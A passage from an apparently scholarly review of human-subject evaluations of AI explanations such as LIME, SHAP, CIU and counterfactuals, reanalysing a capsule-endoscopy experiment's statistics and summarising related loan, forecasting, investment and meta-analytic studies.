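The participants' written reasons suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. Participants did badly when an explanation contained a convincing detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this as a sign that the model would call police work dangerous.

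### Computed scores in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers compute a score for each explanation instead. For counterfactual explanations, the usual score is proximity, which adds up the changes to the case after dividing each by the feature's range:

Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ

Here xᵢ is the original value of feature i and x′ᵢ is its new value. A lower total is supposed to mean a better explanation. The total treats raising one's income by a tenth of its range as no harder than reducing the requested loan by a tenth of its range.

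Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, compared proximity with people's choices. They gave 20 crowd workers 20 refused loan applications, each with two sets of changes that would get the loan approved. The workers chose the option with the better proximity score in 63.81% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The rate for ordinary pairs could differ, because the researchers selected pairs on which proximity disagreed with a second score. That score weighted the features by how hard the researchers thought each was to change, and it matched only 36.29% of choices.

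People disagreed with the researchers' weights and with each other, so Choudhury and colleagues ran a second study in which they interviewed 41 people twice. They used each person's choices in the first session to estimate how hard that person found it to change each feature. In the second session, people chose the option that suited their own weights over the one with the best raw proximity 80.2% of the time. Many also had firm limits. For example, one participant would not accept any option that required a credit score above 780.

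Personal weights clearly improve the score, but the researchers could calculate them only after interviewing each person for about an hour. The score summarizes what people want and can't replace asking them. The participants were also imagining that they had been refused a loan, so their choices show which advice they found acceptable, not whether they could have followed it.

Liedeker and colleagues computed seven scores for each of 85 counterfactual explanations about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and compared them with lay people's ratings. Across all the explanations, only one score correlated significantly with the overall rating, and only weakly (0.307). It measures how much closer the changed case lies to examples of its new class than to examples of any other. The correlations for the other six were below 0.1 in size, and no combination of scores predicted the ratings reliably.

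The pattern also changed with the topic. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted fewer changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations for obesity, while no score was related to the ratings for heart disease. The direction of these preferences is uncertain, because participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), and they don't mention reversing it before calculating the correlations. With only 25 to 30 explanations per topic, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships, but the absence of one is still informative because a score would need a strong relationship with the ratings to replace people.

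Computed scores remain useful for checking properties that don't depend on people, such as whether a counterfactual changes the model's output. Researchers can use them to discard broken explanations before recruiting participants.

### Language models in place of people

Some researchers now ask language models to act as participants. Hong and Roth did this alongside their experiment with people. Explanations raised the accuracy of the weaker of their two model judges by about 0.31 and that of the stronger by about 0.15, far more than the 0.02 for people. The comparison isn't exact, because the judges' figures cover explanations written by three language models, while the figures for people cover only those written by GPT-4. The judges could apparently also decline to guess, so some of their gain may have come from answering more often.

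On the questions that people also answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. A researcher who had tested these explanations only on models would have greatly overestimated how much they help people.

Lukassen and colleagues also used language models as judges, to test written narratives of SHAP values in electricity forecasts, but reached the opposite conclusion, that explanations don't help. In five experiments with 2,730 judgements, the narratives never improved accuracy, and they seemed to make the judges worse at noticing when a forecast was unreliable. The two judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, had also written the narratives. The earlier study that rated the quality of such narratives highly had also relied on automated grading.

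The first experiment shows why these results are hard to interpret. The judges rated each forecast's error as small, medium, large or very large. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and the model's accuracy figures, and 39.2% of the time when they also had the narrative. But 29 of the 60 errors were medium, so a judge who always answered "medium" would have scored 48%. The judges did worse than that in every condition. This suggests that they could make little use of any of the information, so the task was a weak test of the narratives.

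Lukassen and colleagues describe the language-model judges as standing in for non-expert readers. But a language model can already interpret a list of SHAP values, so a narrative that only rewords the list gives it almost no new information. A lay person who can't interpret the list might learn a lot from the narrative, or might trust it too readily. Researchers have to test the narrative on lay people to find out.

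## Sample size and statistical tests

A researcher has to work out how much of any difference in scores could be due to chance. The capsule-endoscopy experiment is a good example because Knapič and colleagues published enough figures for readers to redo part of the analysis. They don't report how widely individual scores varied, but readers can estimate this from the averages and p-values.

### Changes and final scores

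| Group | Mean correct of 16, unaided | With highlights | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 13.95 | 14.15 | +0.20 |
| SHAP | 14.05 | 13.40 | −0.65 |
| CIU | 14.30 | 14.90 | +0.60 |

With highlights, the CIU group led the LIME group by 0.75 correct decisions and the SHAP group by 1.50. Before anyone had seen a highlight, it was already ahead by 0.35 and 0.25, respectively. Subtracting these initial leads leaves 0.40 over the LIME group and 1.25 over the SHAP group.

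The researchers compared the methods on final scores, which reflect both the effect of the highlights and the groups' starting abilities. Comparing changes in score removes the starting difference but can overcorrect, because a group that starts high partly by luck tends to fall back in the next round. A regression that predicts each person's final score from their unaided score and their method is a good compromise, because it adjusts for starting ability only as far as unaided scores predict final ones.

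### Testing the same people twice

Knapič and colleagues used an independent-samples t-test for all seven hypotheses. This test assumes that the two sets of scores come from unrelated people. The assumption holds when the CIU group is compared with the LIME group, but not for the first three hypotheses, which compare each group with itself.

A paired test is the right choice for those three. It calculates each person's change and asks whether the average change differs from zero. If individual scores have the same variance σ² in both rounds, and a correlation of ρ between rounds, then

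Var(difference) = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

The independent-samples test in effect sets ρ to 0. But people who recognise lesions well without help probably also do well with highlights, which makes ρ positive and the true variance smaller than the test's estimate. If ρ is 0.6, the true variance is 40% of the estimate the test uses. The test then counts steady differences between people as noise and can miss a real change.

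This may have happened to CIU. Its average gain of 0.60 and p-value of 0.158 imply a standard error (the typical chance error in the average) of about 0.42. With a correlation of 0.6, the standard error would fall to 0.26 and the p-value to about 0.035. Any correlation above roughly 0.53 would bring the p-value below 0.05. The changes in the LIME and SHAP groups would need an almost perfect correlation to be significant.

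Settling the matter would require the individual scores. The correlation may be low, since many people scored close to the maximum, which left little room for their scores to differ.

### Seven hypotheses, one threshold

When no real differences exist, a threshold of 0.05 produces a false positive in one test out of 20. With seven independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The seven tests here are not independent because they share groups, so the exact figure is different, but it is still well above 5%.

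The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/7, or about 0.007. The smallest p-value among the seven hypotheses is for CIU's advantage over LIME in judging explanations. It is 0.018 on a two-tailed test and 0.009 on a one-tailed test, both above the corrected threshold.

The Holm procedure gives the same protection and is less strict after the first step. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. That result and all later ones count as non-significant. In the capsule-endoscopy experiment, the smallest p-value is already above its threshold, so no result is significant. Jesus and colleagues used the procedure for the pairwise comparisons in their fraud experiment, with a looser overall threshold of 0.10.

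Baer and colleagues tested five planned comparisons at 0.05 each without correcting for multiple comparisons, arguing that each addressed a distinct question. That is reasonable when each comparison leads to its own conclusion. But Knapič and colleagues drew a general conclusion that CIU performed better, and any of several comparisons could have seemed to support it, so they needed a correction. If they had named CIU against LIME on judging explanations as their main test in advance, its p-value of 0.018 would have been enough.

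The paper contains 60 tests, including the correlations. Dividing the 0.05 significance threshold by 60 gives about 0.0008, and only the p-value for the difference in satisfaction between CIU and LIME, printed as 0.000, is clearly below that. The best-supported finding in the experiment is therefore that people liked CIU's highlights more than LIME's.

### When a one-tailed test is legitimate

A one-tailed test is legitimate if the researchers choose the direction before seeing any data and would treat a result in the opposite direction as no effect. Baer and colleagues met the first condition by registering their prediction that less accurate highlights would lower people's scores. They could reasonably claim to meet the second, since they wanted to know whether reduced correctness does harm.

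The second condition fails for the bowel pictures, so two-tailed tests are the right choice. A hospital would need to know whether highlights made people's decisions worse, and the SHAP group's average did fall. It would also want to know whether LIME was better than CIU.

### How many people a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a study will get a significant result if there is a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. They express the difference in standardised form, d, by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. For two separate groups and a two-tailed threshold of 0.05, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

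n ≈ 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16/d²

In the sample size formula, 1.96 is the z-value for a two-sided 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 is the z-value for 80% power. Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many participants.

| Standardised difference | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 20 |
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 394 |

Estimated from the published averages and p-values, the standard deviation of scores with highlights was about 1.4 in the CIU group, 1.6 in the LIME group and 3.3 in the SHAP group. A standardised difference of 0.9 between CIU and LIME is therefore about 1.35 pictures. The LIME group got 1.85 pictures wrong on average, so for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting CIU's advantage, CIU would have had to prevent nearly three quarters of those mistakes.

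CIU's observed lead of 0.75 pictures is a standardised difference of about 0.5. If the true difference is that large, an experiment with 20 people per group has about 34% power, so it would fail to detect the difference about two times out of three.

Small studies also exaggerate the effects they detect. In the task of judging explanations, the difference between CIU and LIME had to reach about 1.15 out of 12 to be significant. If the true difference were 0.6, a significant result would require an observed difference nearly twice as large. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) cites an analysis of 23,551 randomised trials in medicine, which estimated that significant results overstate effects on average.

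A repeat of the experiment could compare how much each group's scores change between the two rounds. If scores in the two rounds had a correlation of 0.6 and varied as much as before, the study would need about 35 people per group to detect an extra gain of one picture for CIU over LIME, about 130 to detect half a picture, and about 210 to detect the observed 0.40. Lowering the significance threshold to 0.007 to allow for seven hypotheses would add about 60% to each figure, which is a good reason to test fewer hypotheses.

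### Sample sizes in explanation research

Small samples are common in this field. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 studies, which had between 3 and 680 participants each and an average of 95. Fewer than 100 people took part in 81 of them. Suh and colleagues found 128 papers with human evaluations, 13 of which didn't report how many people took part.

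Few researchers explain how they chose their sample size. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 papers from 2012 to 2022. Of the 126 that were purely quantitative, 88.1% reported no power analysis. Papers that justified their sample size tended to have larger samples. About two thirds of the 220 papers drew conclusions about people in general.

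Some recent studies do calculate their sample size in advance. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) calculated that it needed 53 people in each of six conditions, and kept 316 valid responses. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) lowered its significance threshold to 0.0125 because it was testing several hypotheses, then calculated that it needed 244 people in four groups.

Both calculations assumed a conventional "medium" effect, equivalent to a standardised difference of 0.5 between two groups. Explanations may not have effects of that size. *OpenHEXAI* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2024) tested LIME, SHAP and two other methods, along with two control conditions, on two tasks. Based on the results, it estimated that detecting differences in accuracy between the six conditions would require a sample of 154 for judging credit risk and 22,395 for predicting whether released prisoners would reoffend.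 The conditions differed much less in the second task, where average accuracy ranged from 53% to 58%.

A pilot study gives a better starting point. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) fitted a statistical model to data from 57 people, replaced the estimated effects with the effects the researchers wanted to detect, and simulated experiments with 100 to 500 participants. Simulations with 300 participants detected those effects more than 80% of the time. Replacing the estimates was sensible because effects measured on 57 people are unreliable, but the pilot can still show roughly how much people vary.

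A pilot can also show whether there is anything to detect. *Explanations are a Means to an End* proposes first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that contain information they failed to use. If an explanation could correct at most one mistake in 50, a study designed to detect a medium effect is not worth running.

Adding participants can't make up for having too few cases. Liedeker and colleagues used 25 to 30 explanations per topic, which gave 80% power only for correlations of at least 0.5 between computed scores and ratings.

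### What a non-significant result leaves open

A study with 34% power will usually find nothing significant even when the effect is real, so a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that there is no effect. Altman and Bland (1995) make the general point in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*.

A confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of differences that are reasonably compatible with the data. The intervals below are approximate because they are calculated from the published averages and p-values.

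| Comparison | Difference | Two-tailed p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions of 16, CIU minus LIME | 0.75 | 0.120 | −0.2 to 1.7 |
| Correct decisions of 16, CIU minus SHAP | 1.50 | 0.073 | −0.2 to 3.2 |
| Correct decisions of 16, LIME minus SHAP | 0.75 | 0.370 | −0.9 to 2.4 |
| Explanations judged correctly of 12, CIU minus LIME | 1.40 | 0.018 | 0.3 to 2.5 |

CIU's advantage over LIME in correct decisions could be anywhere from slightly negative to 1.7 pictures, which is nearly as many as the LIME group got wrong. The data therefore don't show that the two methods perform equally well or that CIU is better.

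To show that a difference is too small to matter, researchers can use an equivalence test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the method for psychologists. Researchers first decide on the smallest difference that would matter, say one picture in 16. They then test whether the true difference is above −1 and whether it is below +1. If both tests are significant at 0.05, they can conclude that the difference is smaller than one picture in either direction. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −1 and +1. For CIU and LIME, that interval runs from about −0.05 to 1.55, so the experiment shows neither a difference nor equivalence.

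The choice between paired and independent tests also affects the 90% interval for the LIME group's own change. The interval is −0.8 to 1.2 based on the published p-value, but would be about −0.45 to 0.85 with a paired test and a correlation of 0.6 between the paired scores. The experiment might then have supported a firm conclusion that judging the pictures again with LIME's highlights changed scores by less than one picture on average.

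Baer and colleagues decided in advance that a loss of 10 percentage points in accuracy would matter, and tested both for a loss and for the absence of one that large. When the highlights' overlap with the correct region fell from 70% to 55%, accuracy fell by 1.9 points, with an interval from a loss of 7.0 to a gain of 3.2, which rules out a loss of 10 points. When overlap fell from 100% to 85%, accuracy fell by 6.6 points, with an interval from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7. They called this second result inconclusive instead of reporting no effect.

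They call a loss "meaningful" if it is statistically significant and could exceed 10 points, so a loss with this label could still be trivial. For example, they apply it to the loss between 85% and 70% overlap, whose interval starts at 1.9 points.

Showing that two separate groups are equivalent takes many participants. If there is no true difference, a study needs about 70 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a standardised difference as large as 0.5.

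### When one method beats the control and another doesn't

If the correlation between rounds in the bowel experiment was 0.6, a paired test would give a p-value of about 0.035 for the CIU group's gain and about 0.60 for the LIME group's. These two results would not show that CIU helps more than LIME, because CIU's gain was only 0.40 larger and a direct test of that difference would give a p-value of about 0.4.

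Each p-value compares one method with zero, not with the other method. LIME's gain is uncertain enough that it could easily be as large as CIU's. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) shows that the same mistake is possible when p-values are far apart, not only when they fall just on either side of the threshold. For example, two identical experiments could produce p-values of 0.005, which looks like strong evidence, and 0.2, which looks like none. These correspond to effects of 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors. The difference between the effects is only about 1.1 times its own standard error, and chance produces a difference at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

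The conclusion that explanations helped the LIME and CIU groups but not the SHAP group has a similar weakness. To claim that SHAP differs from the others, Knapič and colleagues needed to test whether the changes differed between groups. Assuming a correlation of 0.6, CIU's extra gain of 1.25 over SHAP would have a p-value of about 0.06.

### Modelling each decision

A t-test on total scores reduces 16 decisions to one number and ignores which pictures people got wrong. A mixed-effects logistic model uses all 1,920 decisions in the bowel experiment (60 people, 16 pictures, two rounds). If p is the probability that a decision is correct, the model is

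log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + method + phase + method × phase + person + picture

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. The "method" term accounts for differences between the groups before they saw highlights, and the "phase" term accounts for the change between rounds in a reference group, such as LIME. The method-by-phase term measures how much more or less the other groups changed than the reference group, so it directly tests whether one method's highlights helped more than another's.

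"Person" and "picture" are random effects. The model assumes that people's abilities and the pictures' difficulty each vary around an average, and estimates how much. Decisions by the same person, or about the same picture, tend to be alike, and the random effects account for this.

Odds suit scores near the maximum better than averages do. The CIU group's odds of a correct decision rose by 61%, from 14.30/1.70 (8.4) to 14.90/1.10 (13.5), while the LIME group's rose by 12%. Without adjusting for people and pictures, the method-by-phase term is the ratio of these changes, 1.61/1.12, or about 1.4 in CIU's favour. Calculating its confidence interval would require data on the individual decisions.

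Leaving out person effects can make results look far more certain than they are. If the SHAP group's decisions had been independent, each with an 84% chance of being correct, the standard deviation of the total scores would have been about 1.5. It was about 3.3, so the variance was roughly five times as large. The group's 320 decisions with highlights therefore estimated its average about as precisely as 64 independent decisions would have.

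Ma and colleagues report standard errors of about 0.02 for accuracy in groups of around 30 people who each made 20 decisions. This matches the formula for 600 independent decisions, but because each person made 20 of them, the true uncertainty is probably larger. Jesus and colleagues also based their sample size and tests on the number of purchases, although only three analysts reviewed those purchases.

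Researchers can add terms to the statistical model for other patterns they expect. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 693 people made 7,455 decisions about whether a person or an AI had written a text. The model included each decision's position in the sequence, to account for learning. It also allowed each explanation's effect to differ between human and AI texts, because in a pilot some explanations had seemed to push people towards answering "human". For the bowel pictures, a similar term could show whether highlights help people find lesions or just make them answer "bleeding" more often.

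The results are easiest to interpret as odds ratios with intervals. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) used random effects for people and items, and found that participants who saw only an AI's solution had 28% lower odds of judging it correctly than those who also saw one particular type of explanation. The 95% interval ran from 47% to 3% lower, so the benefit of that explanation could be large or almost nothing.

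In the bowel experiment, everyone saw the highlights second, so the phase term combines their effect with that of practice, and no statistical model can separate the two. *CoAX* (2026) avoided this problem. Each of its 335 participants saw one type of explanation or none. Those who saw an explanation took one test with it and one without it, in random order. The others took two unaided tests, and their results show how much scores change through repetition alone.

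Highlights may help with some pictures and not others. The model can allow for this by letting their effect vary between pictures, but 16 pictures are too few to estimate that variation well. If the model leaves the variation out, the conclusions apply mainly to the pictures in the study.

### Registering the plan

Researchers can compare final scores or changes in scores, use one-tailed or two-tailed tests, and emphasise decisions, understanding or satisfaction. Having all these options makes it easier to find a significant result by accident. Preregistration limits this because researchers publicly record their plan before collecting data. Knapič and colleagues don't mention a preregistration, so readers can't tell which of the seven hypotheses, if any, they considered most important beforehand.

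The plan should also specify when data collection will stop. Patra and Jha simulated studies with no true effect in which researchers checked the results up to 100 times and stopped as soon as p fell below 0.05. The simulation produced a false positive in 37.6% of studies.

Researchers repeating the bowel experiment could plan to use the method-by-phase interaction for CIU against LIME as their main test, with a two-tailed significance threshold of 0.05. The plan would also state the number of participants, the exclusion rules and the smallest difference that would matter. The researchers could still explore satisfaction, time and the correlations if they labelled those results exploratory.

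A Registered Report goes further, because the journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. Patra and Jha cite a comparison in psychology in which 96% of ordinary articles reported support for their first hypothesis, against 44% of Registered Reports. Researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas, which would explain part of the gap, but selective analysis and publication probably explain much of it.

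## Other experiments with LIME and SHAP

The capsule-endoscopy experiment was small and used only pictures. Other experiments have tested LIME, SHAP and similar methods on tables of data, some with far more participants. People often decide better when they see a model's prediction, but adding an explanation usually makes little further difference. None of these experiments included CIU.

### Explanations of biased advice

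An explanation might be especially useful when a model is wrong for a reason people would recognise as unfair. Malhi and colleagues tested this in their 2020 loan experiment. They invented 10,000 loan applications and rejected 80% of those from women and people listed as "other", regardless of their finances. They trained a model on these decisions, showed 65 people from a university its recommendations on 15 applications, and told them only at the end that four were biased.

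The table uses counts from Malhi and colleagues' conference slides. A decision is correct if the person overrode a biased recommendation or followed an unbiased one.

| | Recommendation only (20 people) | With LIME (25 people) | With SHAP (20 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased recommendations overridden | 48 of 80 (60%) | 63 of 100 (63%) | 57 of 80 (71%) |
| Unbiased recommendations overridden | 81 of 220 (37%) | 87 of 275 (32%) | 61 of 220 (28%) |
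| Correct decisions | 62% | 67% | 72% |

The SHAP group did best on every row, but no difference in overriding was significant. The smallest two-tailed p-value was 0.13, for SHAP's lower rate of overriding unbiased recommendations. The paper reports this correctly, but in the slides the researchers call two results significant, including LIME's effect on biased recommendations, which has a p-value of 0.71. They also say LIME was better than SHAP at prompting people to override biased recommendations, apparently because they compared the totals, 63 and 57, without allowing for the five extra people in the LIME group.

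SHAP may still have helped. If the true effect on biased recommendations is as large as the observed one, an experiment would need about 85 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

A bigger problem is that overriding a biased recommendation doesn't show that someone noticed the bias. A person who saw a woman with a good income and few debts might have approved her loan without thinking about why the model had rejected her. In every group, participants also overrode more than a quarter of the unbiased recommendations, so many seem to have followed their own judgement. Someone who accepted all 15 recommendations would have made 73% correct decisions, more than any group did, but would have rejected all four applicants whom the model had treated unfairly.

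Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, asked participants directly whether they had noticed anything. They analysed data from 294 people who played hiring managers and chose between pairs of job candidates. Participants made 20 choices alone, 20 with recommendations from a supposed AI, and then 20 alone again. When a pair included a man and a woman, the AI always recommended the man to some participants and always the woman to others. Half of the participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, such as that the AI would have picked the other candidate if her education score had been higher.

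Participants followed about 70% of the recommendations, and explanations made no significant difference (p = 0.123). Only eight of the 294 participants reported any systematic bias. The explanations could hardly have revealed the bias, because they covered only qualifications. They were also false, since a better education score would not have changed a recommendation that depended on gender.

In the last 20 choices, people who had seen only recommendations moved towards the gender the AI had favoured, while those who had also seen explanations moved away from it (p = 0.003 for the interaction). Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations provoked a reaction against the AI's preferences. That is possible, but the result comes from a subsample of 130 people who had seen equally qualified candidates both before and after using the AI. The researchers also recruited the four groups one after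 another, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The finding needs replication before anyone relies on it.

### Forecasts that people rated but did not use

Malhi, Knapič and Främling also worked on a sales forecasting experiment, reported in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (Saluja, Malhi and colleagues, 2021). A model used figures such as the number of meetings with important clients to predict how many deals a Finnish consultancy would close each month. Sixty people, again mostly from a university, each saw ten forecasts. Twenty saw LIME explanations, 20 saw SHAP explanations and 20 saw only the data and the forecast.

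Participants answered a yes-or-no question about their understanding after each case and rated the experience at the end. They never made a decision or forecast of their own, so there are no decision results to compare.

| Outcome | LIME | SHAP | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which people answered yes, of 200 | 86 | 82 | 7 |
| Mean satisfaction with explanations, 0 to 5 | 2.95 | 2.60 | not asked |
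| Found explanations good enough to trust the forecasts | 55% | 31.6% | not asked |
| Mean user-experience rating, 0 to 5 | 3.60 | 3.05 | 3.95 |

Saluja and colleagues conclude that LIME and SHAP greatly helped people understand the forecasts. The differences from the control group are large (p = 0.00008 for LIME and 0.001 for SHAP), but the groups answered different questions. People with explanations said whether the explanation had helped them understand the forecast, while the control group said whether they understood it. Someone could find a chart a little helpful and still not understand the forecast. Although their question was easier to answer "yes" to, people with explanations answered "no" more often than "yes".

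LIME scored higher than SHAP on every rating, but judging by the published figures, none of the differences is significant. In the capsule-endoscopy experiment, by contrast, people were much more satisfied with SHAP than with LIME. The ranking probably depends more on what the researchers showed participants than on the methods themselves.

The control group gave the highest user-experience rating, which the researchers suggest may have been because it had less to read. Its lead over LIME could easily be due to chance, but its lead over SHAP probably isn't (p ≈ 0.025, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations). Yet 95% of the control group said that explanations would make the forecasts easier to trust, so people may want explanations but find them a nuisance when they get them.

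People found LIME and SHAP about equally helpful, but their answers reveal little about the explanations. For December 2018, for example, LIME gave the most weight to the time that sales staff had spent in meetings, which it marked as lowering the forecast. SHAP gave the most weight to meetings about important clients the month before, and all five of the features it displayed raised the forecast. Both charts could be correct because the methods measure different things, but a manager who wanted to close more deals might have drawn different lessons from them.

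### Accuracy with and without an explanation

Two experiments provide better evidence about decisions because they measured how often people were right. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) studied alerts, which are positive predictions that a person has to confirm or dismiss. Banks use alerts to flag possible fraud, but the researchers chose topics that students would know something about.

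In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates on a machine learning course judged ten people whom a model had classified as earning more than $50,000 a year. They saw five facts about each person and the model's confidence, gave an answer, then saw a SHAP explanation and answered again. Accuracy was 59% before the explanation and 61% after (p = 0.346). An equivalence test ruled out a difference of 5 percentage points or more in either direction.

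That is stronger evidence than a non-significant result alone, though the test treated 978 pairs of answers as independent when they came from 102 people. As in the capsule-endoscopy experiment, the explanation always came second, so practice or reluctance to change an answer could have affected the result. The students also judged separate sets of cases with and without SHAP, and their ratings of mental effort were almost identical, at 4.81 and 4.74 on a nine-point scale.

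Weerts and colleagues fixed the order problem in a second experiment. They gave 57 people, mostly graduate students, alerts about pupils' maths grades. One group saw SHAP explanations for only one set of pupils, and the other group saw them for only the other set. Again they found no significant effect, but this result is much less informative. The estimated odds of a correct answer were 1.13 times as high with SHAP, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 2.61, so SHAP could have halved the odds or more than doubled them.

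*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) tested anchors, a rule-based successor to LIME by the researchers who developed LIME. An anchor is a set of conditions that is enough to fix the model's prediction locally, whatever the values of the other features. For example, the model might predict a high income for a person like this as long as they are married and have a degree.

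The researchers recruited 300 people through Mechanical Turk and assigned 50 to each of six conditions. Half predicted whether people had high incomes, and the other half predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Within each task, one group had no AI, one saw the AI's prediction, and one saw the prediction with an anchor. Everyone judged 50 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

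When predicting incomes, where the AI was about 84% accurate, people did better with its prediction than without it (p < 0.01). Adding the anchor made no significant difference (p = 0.28). When predicting reoffending, neither the prediction nor the anchor significantly changed people's accuracy. The AI could help less there, since it was right about 69% of the time and people alone were right 63.7% of the time.

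Explanations didn't help people beat the AI either. Ten of the 100 people who saw only predictions were more accurate than the AI on their cases, compared with four of the 100 who saw anchors.

Alufaisan and colleagues argue that low statistical power doesn't explain the lack of an effect. That is fair for medium-sized effects, which they had planned for, but their experiment couldn't rule out a small benefit. Combining results from several experiments is a better way to look for one.

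### LIME changes what people pay attention to

An explanation can influence people without making them more accurate. In the second experiment by Weerts and colleagues, participants wrote down their reasons. For one pupil, 1 of 17 people without SHAP mentioned higher education, compared with 8 of 27 who had seen a large SHAP value for it. The researchers found similar shifts for five of the 14 pupils.

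Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021), in *Expl(AI)ned*, studied these shifts in an investment game with 607 online participants. An investor could keep ten units of money or give them to a borrower, who chose whether to repay. Investors who gave the money ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had made their choices in an earlier study. Investors saw ten traits of each borrower, such as patience, competitiveness and gender.

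Investors judged ten borrowers without a model, then 20 others with a model's predictions, and finally the first ten again without the model. While they had the predictions, 301 investors also saw LIME bars showing how each trait had affected the prediction, and 306 did not. The model's predictions were correct for 70% of the borrowers.

LIME gave the most importance to competitiveness, followed by patience and gender, and the investors who saw its bars gave these traits more weight. The influence of competitiveness on the probability of investing grew the most, by 7.9 percentage points per standard deviation compared with the group without explanations. The influence of agreeableness, which LIME marked as unimportant, fell by 4.7 points.

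The increases partly persisted when investors judged the first ten borrowers again without the model, but the decrease for agreeableness did not. Bauer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, in which people accept explanations that support their beliefs and disregard those that don't. They also conclude that people have to trust the model's accuracy before they learn from it, because the weights changed mainly among investors who thought it was right at least 75% of the time. But they analysed trusting and less trusting investors separately and did not test whether the changes differed between the two groups.

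In the investment game, people who saw LIME explanations in which being male counted against a borrower relied more on gender themselves. These results cast doubt on the hope behind the loan experiment, that people who see gender among a model's reasons will reject its advice. Whether people object to the use of a trait or start using it themselves probably depends on whether they already think its use is unfair, but neither experiment tested this.

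Bauer and colleagues focused on how investors weighed the traits. A change in these weights could make decisions better or worse. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, cites later work by Bauer's team in which such changes worsened performance.

### Pooled results

Haag's meta-analysis combines the results of 33 studies from 27 articles and gives more weight to the more precise ones. In each study, people chose between options and the researchers knew the right answer. Haag excluded experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, so the capsule-endoscopy experiment and those by Weerts and colleagues would not qualify.

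The table gives the results as standardised differences.

| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% interval or p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with explanation, against unaided | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Prediction with explanation, against prediction alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, studies with low risk of bias | 0.05 | p = 0.38 |
| The same, studies with some concerns | 0.11 | p = 0.02 |
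| The same, studies with high risk of bias | 0.28 | p < 0.01 |

Most of the benefit over working unaided therefore seems to come from the prediction. In the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was about 11 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 standard deviations is about one extra correct decision in 100. An experiment would need nearly 2,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

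Even that figure may be too high. The apparent benefit was larger in weaker studies, such as those that didn't explain how they assigned people to groups. Without the studies at high risk of bias, the estimate fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. Haag found no sign that researchers had left unfavourable results unpublished.

The near-zero average hides some variation between tasks, since explanations helped a great deal in some and did harm in others, but this variation was smaller than the mixed literature might suggest. Five unusual results accounted for most of the variation beyond chance, and removing them left the average almost unchanged at 0.10. The type of explanation, whether feature attributions, counterfactuals or similar examples, made no significant difference. Haag suggests that an explanation's fit with the task may matter more than its type, but the meta-analysis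 didn't test this.

### Do people ignore explanations?

Explanations can't improve decisions if people don't read them, and *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) found evidence, almost by accident, that many people don't. Its 283 online participants predicted whether university students would drop out, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answers. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it.

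The instruction appeared in the easiest case, where everyone had already reached the same answer as the AI and had little reason to read further, so the result doesn't show that 87% ignored every explanation. Across all cases, people spent about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. They seem to have read explanations selectively, which is sensible if the aim is to settle a disagreement.

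The changes in reasons and weights found by Weerts, Bauer and their colleagues also show that many people take in explanations. Inattention may weaken the effect of an explanation, but it can't account for people who take one in and still decide no better. If inattention were the main problem, explanations should at least help when the AI is wrong, because careful readers would then disagree with it. In the visual-puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people solved 33.67% of the puzzles that the AI got wrong, both before and after they saw an explanation.

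### Do explanations make people follow the model?

Another possibility is that explanations persuade people to accept both correct and incorrect predictions, so the gains and losses partly cancel out.

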